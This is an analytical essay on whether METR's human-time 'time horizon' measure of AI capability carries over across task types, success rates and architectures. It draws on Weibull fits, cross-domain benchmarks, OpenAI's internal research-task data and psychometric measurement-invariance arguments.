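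METR also tried other curves for Claude Opus 4.6 and adjusted for errors in the human times. One version gave horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%. This 80% horizon is 18% of the 50% horizon, still well below the 32% Ord predicted. METR considers these adjustments very uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much equally long tasks differ in difficulty. If so, Ord's prediction is even further off.

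Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably isn't constant but falls as a task goes on. He changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

$$p = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When $k$ is below 1, an agent does worse than that formula predicts on tasks shorter than its horizon and better on longer ones. Hamilton's values of $k$ for leading models were between about 0.6 and 0.9, which would put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon between 44 and 82 minutes. When METR tested how well several curves predicted results on task families it had left out, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own, so the data don't favour either shape.

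Results from repeated runs also conflict with the idea of a single constant risk of failure. If chance decided each run, six runs at a task near an agent's horizon would almost never all end the same way. By Ord's formula, GPT-5's six runs should all agree on fewer than one in ten of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, but they agreed on about two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. The runs at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run were independent. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends much more on the task than on luck.

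Ord had anticipated this possibility in a footnote. Some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and the risk across a mixture of them then appears to fall over time. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, whereas the simple formula predicts 58 minutes. On 12-hour tasks it succeeds 30% of the time instead of the predicted 6%, and almost all of those successes are on tasks where its half-life is 16 hours. No single half-life describes this agent, because its success rate declines faster on some kinds of task than on others.

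### The objection that duration is arbitrary

Some critics think METR should not have measured difficulty by duration at all. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises METR's tasks but calls the measure "weird and arbitrary". How long people take to count the words in a text depends almost entirely on its length, or on whether they know how its script separates words. How long they take to answer a question depends on what they already know and which tools they have. Marcus and Davis suspect that one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. The four-minute horizon that METR's chart gave GPT-4 would then result from which tasks METR happened to choose.

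They also ask where songwriting belongs on the chart. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. The average of those two times would not describe how hard it is to write a song.

The best reply is that human time only has to predict difficulty on average over a collection of tasks, just as age predicts children's height although some eight-year-olds are taller than some ten-year-olds. METR's rules also exclude the most awkward examples. Counting the words in a very long text doesn't qualify as a long task because it is a short task repeated many times, and songwriting has no criterion of success that a program could check. For the tasks that remain, the relationship Kwa and colleagues found between human time and difficulty is strong.

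This reply answers the objection that duration is meaningless, but not the objection that the estimated horizon depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes are much smaller than the fortyfold difference that Marcus and Davis imagine, but METR was trying to measure the same thing both times. Someone who deliberately chose unusual tasks could change the estimate much more.

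An average relationship also holds only for the machines tested. Ord makes this point about current systems, which fail some spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly but can do rote mathematics that would take people an extremely long time. METR's collection contains few tasks of either kind. A system much better at spatial reasoning than at writing code could weaken the relationship even on the existing tasks. Success rates also follow human time more closely in some fields than in others.

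### Why longer tasks might be harder

Whether the relationship would hold for a different architecture depends on what causes it. One possible cause is Ord's chain of short tasks, in which each step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it still makes these mistakes but learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of them, it completes the task 90% of the time.

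Language models have already become better at recovering from their mistakes. In one of METR's debugging tasks, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never managed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed several times to edit the file, but then rewrote it from scratch. An architecture that tested every step before continuing could prevent most failures caused by uncorrected mistakes, at least in work where a reliable test exists.

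People's success also seems to fall more slowly than Ord's formula predicts. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From this, the formula predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that the slow decline could also come from combining people of different ability, for the same reason that a mixture of tasks produces one.

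Longer tasks usually also require keeping track of more information, which gave models trouble in METR's repository problems. A new kind of memory might remove this difficulty. A task that takes people hours because they must read 50 files could then be easy for models, while one that takes just as long because it needs a new idea would remain hard.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* distinguishes a task's number of subtasks from its intrinsic difficulty. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to write code for graphics processors that makes a program 30 times faster. The task takes that long at least partly because the problem is hard, and checking each step for mistakes would not supply the necessary insight. A different architecture would probably change which problems are hard in this way, but it couldn't make all hard problems easy. Some of the apparent effect of length may also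 come from messiness, because Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks tend to be messier and that METR has very few short, messy ones. A system that coped well with unclear feedback would therefore decline less in performance as tasks got longer.

If a new architecture removed several of these causes, its success rate would decline more slowly with human time, and its horizon would become hard to interpret. Suppose two systems both complete 60% of one-hour tasks. The first has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, typical of the language models in METR's first paper, which gives it a horizon of 1.6 hours. The second has a slope of 0.1, which gives it a horizon of nearly 17 hours. If both improve to 62% on one-hour tasks with the same slopes, the first system's horizon grows to 1.8 hours and the second's to 30.

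## How one system's reading changes with the kind of work

The third premise in the case for a neutral human scale is that a reading from one kind of work, which for METR is mostly software, carries over to other kinds. Researchers can test this premise without a new architecture by comparing the same language models on different kinds of work.

### Time horizons beyond software

The broadest comparison so far is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks and estimated time horizons from scores that others had mostly already published. Several of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which a system can partly pass by guessing, so METR added a guessing rate $c$ to its usual curve. In the standard form of such a correction, the predicted success rate is

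$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

With four possible answers, $c$ is 25%. When a question is exactly as long as a system's horizon $h$, the system gets the answer without guessing half the time and guesses correctly in a quarter of the remaining cases, so its success rate is 62.5%.

For some benchmarks, METR had separate scores for easy and hard problems and could estimate both the horizon and the slope $\beta$. For others it had only a total score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce that total. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

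The shortcut is less reliable on other benchmarks. If a model solves 90% of a set of 20-minute problems, its horizon is more than four hours with a slope of 0.6 but only 71 minutes with a slope of 1.2. METR saw this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Its real slope is well above 0.6, so the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini far too long a horizon.

The human times were also much rougher than those for METR's own tasks. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, METR averaged two experts' times per question. For OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer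 through its screen, METR used the lengths of human demonstrations.

METR also adjusted for failed human attempts this time. Where it knew the human success rate, it counted the total time a series of people would spend until one of them finished. People succeed on 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the demonstration times by 0.72, which lengthened them by more than a third. It did not correct the times in its own collection this way, so its software horizons may be too short relative to these horizons.

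| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | – | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in software could thus have had a horizon of about two minutes when operating a computer. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of this gap. They occurred in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined in the OSWorld paper, although the agents had often planned the right steps. But they can't explain all of it, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents can read a website's structure as text.

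For driving, METR used reports of how far Tesla's software drove on average before the driver had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the risk of a takeover is constant, the 50% horizon is the average time between takeovers multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, so an average of 100 minutes between takeovers would mean a horizon of about 69 minutes. The slow progress may reflect Tesla as much as driving itself, since METR thinks that Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. Tesla's software is also not a language model, so the comparison changes the kind of system as well as the kind of work.

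METR found that time horizons grew exponentially or faster in every field where it could measure a trend, but it expected horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in these benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and METR suspects that benchmark creators choose fields where they expect progress soon.

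### Newer readings

These figures are out of date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times the 100 minutes of early 2025, though METR measured the week-long figure on a newer collection of tasks.

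Computer use has also improved. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, slightly more than people do. OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes each, so a 75% success rate and a slope of 0.6 imply a horizon of only about seven minutes. By the same calculation, people's horizon would be about six minutes, so a short horizon on OSWorld no longer means that the model is worse than people. Only longer tasks could show how far its ability extends.

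The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, tracks a separate trend for cybersecurity. It estimates how long an expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete unaided. In late 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months. In early 2026 it lowered the estimated doubling time to under five months, and that spring's strongest models were ahead of even the faster trend. The institute's results support METR's finding of rapid exponential growth, but they come from different tasks and different time estimates, so an hour on one scale need not equal an hour on the other.

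### Fields where length hardly matters

METR found that longer tasks were barely harder on some benchmarks. It did not report a horizon for benchmarks where more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Questions about videos are the clearest example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would give it a horizon of about 17 hours, longer than the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in software two years later, even though the older model is not more capable.

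A person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so the video's length does not measure human working time. METR therefore used CG-Bench, which records how much of each video someone needs to see to answer the question. It ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on the benchmark's 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. METR attributes this to questions about long videos needing about as many steps as questions about short ones. Human times might predict success better, but METR found none for such questions.

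Price was no better at predicting success. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the fee a client paid had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. This surprised METR, since the jobs seem similar to those in other realistic software benchmarks.

The relationship can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict how well GPT-4 Turbo did, but it only weakly predicted the results of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini failed few questions, and its failures were hardly more common on the questions that took experts longest. A field can therefore have a usable time horizon for one generation of models but not for the next.

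### Why hour-long horizons didn't automate hour-long work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, asked in 2025 why models with a time horizon of about an hour had not automated more ordinary work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and some take less than ten minutes, yet people still write them themselves. Some users may not know what the models can do, but Epoch AI gave three reasons it considered more fundamental.

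A horizon applies only to the field it was measured in. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI pointed out that a similar chart for chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, and would give today's programs horizons of decades. These figures rest on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking about a move for ten years. But the example shows that a single field can be misleading when a machine is unusually good at it.

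Another reason is reliability. The best model at the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Epoch AI extrapolated a 99% horizon of less than one minute. People aren't perfectly reliable either, and METR's baseliners also had failures. How much reliability matters also depends on the job, and Epoch AI concedes it doesn't know what success rate most work requires.

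The remaining reason is that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. Answering an email about a job requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Following up on a project requires knowing what people said in a meeting the assistant didn't attend. Splitting work into small pieces doesn't help, because each piece then depends on the others, so a machine that could do any one-second task still couldn't run the economy.

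Missing context would hold back a system of any design. No system, however capable, could answer the email without the recipient's calendar. But systems may differ greatly in how well they use context once they have it, and METR's self-contained tasks provide little evidence of that.

### Two tests of long professional work

In autumn 2025, two new benchmarks tested models on long tasks from a wide range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval collected work from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The tasks took them about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same field then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the top-scoring model when GDPval launched, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

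The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. Reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as a substitute for the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

The difference in task length explains only part of this gap. If success declined with METR's usual slope of 0.6, a system that scored 47.6% on seven-hour tasks would score 37% on 11.5-hour tasks and 21% on 29-hour tasks. The actual score was 2.5%, so something other than length must also have mattered.

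Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models produce fairly easily. Many of the freelance projects instead require animation, architectural drawings, product designs or sound, and the agent has to make several files fit together.

The pass marks were different too. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval, each would win about half of the comparisons, apart from ties, so a score near 50% is already close to a professional's. A good freelancer can expect clients to accept nearly all finished projects, so the equivalent score on the Remote Labor Index is close to 100%. A report with a small error may still beat a colleague's mediocre one on GDPval, while a client may reject an otherwise good animation because one scene is missing. Someone would have to grade the same work by both rules to find out how much of the gap comes from the pass mark.

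GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare machines with people on paid work that takes many hours, but their results continued to diverge. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, while the best acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index was still in single digits. An employer would draw opposite conclusions from the two results.

### Work that needs judgment

METR uses tasks that a program can score. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This training is harder for work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. METR's readings could therefore be highest for the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

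In November 2026, METR tested models on the other kind of work alongside the longer tasks in its new collection. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) also used to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

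The models had still improved. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if a model can clear the bar without being useful in practice. But Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment, so the published accounts don't fully agree.

Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes. If so, models that can complete programming that would take a person a week did worse than people at a much shorter task. More such tasks would be needed to tell whether length matters within this kind of work. Matt Putz, a co-author of Kinniment and colleagues' paper on the new tests, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

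### Success rates inside OpenAI

Success also varies widely within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them. From March to October, the completion rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

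TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, list the results by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
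| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

The tasks in the top and bottom rows probably differ in length, since it may take a person a few minutes to check on a training run and several days to write software for running models. If they were equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% would correspond to time horizons about 40 times apart, given how slowly success rates decline with task length in OpenAI's data. Even if length explained half of the gap, a single horizon for "AI research" would be far too short for some of the work and far too long for the rest.

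The agents do badly at some kinds of programming, even though METR's collection is mostly programming. A benchmark result evidently doesn't always carry over to other work in the same field.

### A gap of 33 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used such company data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. From the models' scores on general benchmarks, one would expect 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

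For OpenAI, that expected horizon would be nearly nine hours. Naam extrapolated it from index scores, using a rule of thumb that converts them into hours. The longest 80% horizon he gives from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. The models differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that part of the 33-fold gap comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tasks.

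Much of the remaining gap may come from whose time is used as the baseline. METR times skilled newcomers, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. In METR's small experiment with its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths describe a researcher who knows the company's code, a task rated at 16 minutes might take one of METR's baseliners 160 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about three. If they describe a newcomer, familiarity with the code explains none of the gap.

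OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post in the same series, defines the length of a task as "the estimated time a human would take" without specifying how well that person knows the code. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so any systematic error in the estimates directly shifts OpenAI's horizon.

METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a known solution, while a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and says the size of this correction doesn't change his conclusions much. The correction doesn't account for the files, conversations and habits that a researcher takes for granted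 when asking for feasible work.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to the agents, and OpenAI warns that this mix may have changed as the models improved. The success rates understate the models' progress if the researchers moved on to harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid delegating.

Finally, the two organisations record success differently. METR's agents work without human help, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. OpenAI had an AI system examine its researchers' sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In its September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks that agents completed without intervention, which is a stricter standard. Under that standard, a task may count as a failure because a researcher stepped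 in to save time, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded alone. If the true success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks were 60% instead of 46%, the agents' horizon would more than double.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This conclusion depends on the choice of 80%. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, we can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March and again through those for October.

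| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew in those seven months, as Naam says. But the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months, not much more slowly than on METR's chart. The curve became flatter because the success rate improved more on the longer tasks. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks used here, so the 80% figures are especially uncertain. Still, the same data can show near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate chosen.

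Naam is right that METR's hours shouldn't be read as the length of work a company can hand over to an AI. His factor of 33 is less useful as a correction, because it combines an extrapolation, a difference between newcomers and insiders, vague requests and a different way of counting successes. Only some of these would stay the same for another kind of system. A system with an architecture that let it absorb a company's code and past conversations as thoroughly as a long-serving employee might do nearly as well inside OpenAI as on METR's tasks. Dividing its benchmark horizon by 33 would then greatly understate its capability.

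## When the same reading means the same capability

The last premise in the case for a neutral human scale is that two systems with the same reading have the same capability for the purposes the reading serves. This premise can be false even if METR times people perfectly and longer tasks are harder for both systems. A time horizon summarizes the results of many tasks in one number, so two systems can get the same number by succeeding on different tasks. We can calculate how much this can matter with simple arithmetic, without waiting for a new kind of system.

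### What comparability requires

Psychometricians faced the same problem when they gave one test to people from different countries or cultures. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing human tests of AI with tests made for AI, gives a standard definition of measurement invariance, published by Meredith in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is a person's test result, $\xi$ is the ability we want to measure, and $g$ is the person's group. $F$ gives the probabilities of the possible results. Once we know a person's ability, knowing their group must not change our prediction of their result.

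For AI systems, the groups are architectures and the results are passes and failures. A scale is comparable between two architectures if systems with the same ability have the same chance of success on each task, regardless of architecture.

A task that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Suppose two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but only one knows cricket. A problem about run rates is harder for the other pupil, so it shows DIF.

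An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models with the same estimated level of the trait being tested pass it at different rates depending on their group. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The 48 closed models passed 78% of the items on average, and the 33 models in a broadly open-weight group passed 51%. This gap alone does not show DIF, because the second group may simply refuse less often. Detecting DIF requires comparing models with the same estimated tendency to refuse, item by item.

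Differential item functioning (DIF) can be large even when only the language of a question changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult the same questions are for language models in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions showed significant DIF. On MMLU the average was 32%, but in Swahili it was 69%. Across both tests, the shift in difficulty changed a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for the questions with significant DIF. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, cutting a task to a third of its length raises the chance of success from 50% to 72%, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 88%. A new architecture could cause more or less DIF than a translation.

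A scale can be accurate for comparing two machines even if it doesn't treat people and machines alike. For example, language models read instructions much faster than people do, but this doesn't distort a comparison between a language model and a new system that reads just as fast.

Nguyen and Fithian use "comparability" in another sense, to mean that equal jumps at different points on the scale represent equal gains. A scale could have that property for language models and still not allow a fair comparison between them and other systems.

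### Two systems with a horizon of 31 minutes

Suppose system L has a time horizon of 240 minutes on software tasks and 4 minutes on visual tasks, which require it to watch a changing scene and respond. System N has the reverse. Both have a slope of 0.6 on each kind of task. L's profile is plausible. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours.

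If half of the tasks of every length are software and half are visual, the average success rate of either system is

$$\bar p(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{240}(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{4}(t)$$

where $p_h(t)$ is METR's curve for a horizon of $h$ minutes. The average crosses 50% at the geometric mean of the two horizons, $\sqrt{240 \times 4}$, or about 31 minutes. A 31-minute software task is 2.95 doublings below L's software horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2.95, or −1.77, and L succeeds about 85% of the time. On a 31-minute visual task, L succeeds about 15% of the time. For N the two rates are reversed.

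Both systems therefore have a horizon of 31 minutes, although one usually succeeds where the other usually fails. On four-hour software tasks, L succeeds half the time and N about 3% of the time. Neither could replace the other in practice. A company that already uses L would gain little from a second copy, but if it bought N and gave each system the work it is good at, their combined horizon would be four hours.

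The equality also depends on the mix of tasks. The table adds a system M, a later version of L with twice L's horizon on each kind of work. Each horizon is the task length, in minutes, at which average success crosses 50%. METR fits a single curve to all the results, so its figures would differ somewhat.

| Share of software tasks | L | N | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 140 | 14 |
| 50% | 31 | 31 | 62 |
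| 80% | 140 | 7 | 280 |

L's horizon is 20 times as long as N's on a collection that is 80% software, but N's is 20 times as long as L's on one that is 20% software. M's horizon is twice L's on every mix because M and L have the same profile. A chart of only L and its successors would show steady growth on any of the three collections, but it would not show how much the mix of tasks matters for N.

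### A longer horizon with more failures

The ranking of two systems can also change with the success rate, even on a single kind of work. Suppose system P has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1.2, while system Q has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.5. Q is ahead by a factor of two on METR's usual chart.

We divide $\ln 4$ by the slope to find how many doublings the 80% horizon is below the 50% horizon. For P, the 80% horizon is 1.16 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 27 minutes. For Q, it is 2.77 doublings below 120 minutes, or about 18 minutes. P is therefore ahead on a chart of 80% horizons.

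Their curves cross at about 37 minutes, where both systems succeed 70% of the time. On five-minute tasks, P fails about 1% of the time and Q about 9%. On eight-hour tasks, P succeeds about 3% of the time and Q 27%. P is better for someone who needs many small jobs done without supervision, while Q is better for long problems where an occasional success is valuable and a failure does little harm.

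Among language models, real differences in slope may be small. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on eleven of twelve measures, a formula with one slope for all systems predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's separate slopes did. If all systems have the same slope, their curves never cross, and the ranking is the same at every success rate. But using the shared slope for a new system that behaved like P would hide its reliability on short tasks.

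### Three claims about carrying over

The weakest claim one can make for a human scale is that its procedure works for any system. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at success rate $q$ as

$$\mathrm{th}_q = p^{-1}(q)$$

where $p(t)$ is the system's average success rate on tasks of length $t$ drawn from a chosen distribution, and $p^{-1}$ converts a success rate back into a length. This requires only that the system can attempt the tasks and that its success rate falls as they get longer. The architecture appears nowhere in the definition.

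The procedure doesn't need human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's general method, capability anchoring, researchers estimate how hard each task is for AI systems and relate this to some outside property of the tasks. A system's horizon is the value of that property at which it has an even chance of success. They suggest that for robotics the best property may not be human time. So the fact that a procedure yields a number for a new system is weak evidence that the number means what it meant for the old ones. And because the definition averages over a distribution of tasks, a horizon always describes a system's performance on a particular set of tasks.

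A stronger claim is that a system with a longer horizon is more capable, whatever its architecture. This is true for every mix of tasks if one system is at least as good as the other on each kind of work at each length, as M is when compared with L. No ranking of L and N holds for every mix, but someone who knows that most of the work is software can rank L above N without knowing the exact share.

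The strongest claim is that a given horizon, such as four hours, means the same capability in both systems. This requires comparability, or at least that the differences between the systems don't matter for the purpose at hand. A forecast that some event will follow once horizons reach a month depends on this claim if a new architecture is the first to reach that length.

METR's main conclusion is about how fast language models' horizons grow, and it could be right even if those horizons were no guide to other systems. In a January 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa regards the long-run growth rate and the date at which it leads to a one-month horizon as the paper's most important results, rather than any particular model's horizon. He also sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

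*Position* also describes a weaker form of invariance between groups, called metric invariance. It requires that a given gain in ability raise the expected results by the same amount in both groups, but it lets them start from different levels. If this held for two architectures, we could compare how fast they improve without knowing which was ahead.

### Scholl's objection

Adam Scholl's essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises doubts about the ranking as well as the number. He argues that people are our only examples of capable agents, so a good measure of agency should help describe how people differ. He cannot think of any sense in which Isaac Newton's or James Watt's achievements came from a longer time horizon.

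Scholl also doubts that time can be a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon spent about five years developing information theory, and Roald Amundsen spent about three years sailing the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't mean the voyage was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand is hard for different reasons than persuading a president to end a war. If there are several kinds of difficulty, there are also several kinds of ability, and two systems can have the same total while differing in each kind, as L and N do.

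A further objection concerns which tasks get into a benchmark. Writing an automatic scoring program requires knowing in advance what a solution looks like, and Scholl thinks problems where this is known tend to be easier than those where it isn't. Developers can also train systems directly on the problems that can be scored, so he expects benchmark scores to overstate what current systems can do elsewhere. The overstatement may differ between architectures. A system that learned mainly in some other way might get the same horizon as a language model but be better at work that no program can score.

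Scholl questions whether we can use progress on simple tasks to forecast when AI will transform the world. He compares this to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the moon landing. But he concedes that a measure can be useful without reflecting anything fundamental. Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, turned out to predict much more than skill at completing patterns.

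One reader replied that METR had found an empirical trend, which doesn't need a theory. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size and training data, are useful although nobody can derive from first principles why lower error brings so many abilities. Scholl answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that it is unclear what even they imply about dates. The reader's reply is a good defence of the trend among language models. But without knowing why the trend exists, we can't tell whether it extends to systems that weren't part of it.

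Another reader offered such an explanation. To solve a hard problem, an agent has to search through possible steps and build a picture of how the situation works. The number of possible paths multiplies with every step, so human time roughly indicates how much search a task requires. Any system that plans would face the same growth, so human time would also be a meaningful measure for systems other than language models. The reader excluded repetitive work such as shovelling, which takes a long time but little search.

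The reader acknowledged that this argument assumes people and machines solve problems by the same principle, and that a system whose first guesses are very good may need far less search. Someone else in the discussion observed that a competition problem can be easy for a person who knows the right technique and very hard for one who doesn't. The amount of search therefore depends on both the task and the solver, and two architectures may start with different techniques.

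The reader who imagined aliens with enormous working memories replied to the Newton example that machines have different limits from people, so a measure that fails to describe human genius may still work for AI. Scholl agreed that AI might need other measures, but said we don't yet know which. If the time horizon can work for language models but not for people because their limits differ, it can also fail for the next architecture for the same reason.

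### Weights that come from the work

A better answer to Scholl, for practical purposes, is that the people who want work done determine which tasks matter, regardless of the machine. If 80% of a company's work is software, L's horizon of 140 minutes and N's of 7 minutes describe what the company will experience, and it has no reason to care that the order would be reversed elsewhere. The horizon then forecasts success on a defined body of work, and time doesn't have to measure a single underlying ability.

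This works when somebody has defined the body of work and chosen the tasks to match it. METR's collection doesn't yet meet this condition, because METR had no strict rule for choosing the tasks. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Those models are currently language models, so work that seems far beyond them gets little weight, even if a new architecture could do it immediately.

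An average over useful work is also the wrong measure for some purposes. Someone who wants to misuse a system chooses a task it is good at rather than a representative sample, so its strongest dangerous ability matters more than its average.

The problem might also shrink as systems improve. A system that can do everything people do has no gaps in its profile, so two such systems have fewer ways to differ. Suppose L improves until its horizons are 960 minutes for software and 240 for visual tasks, and N improves until its horizons are 240 minutes for software and 960 for visual tasks. On a collection that is 80% software, L's horizon would be about 740 minutes and N's about 310, a difference of a factor of 2.4, compared with 20 before.

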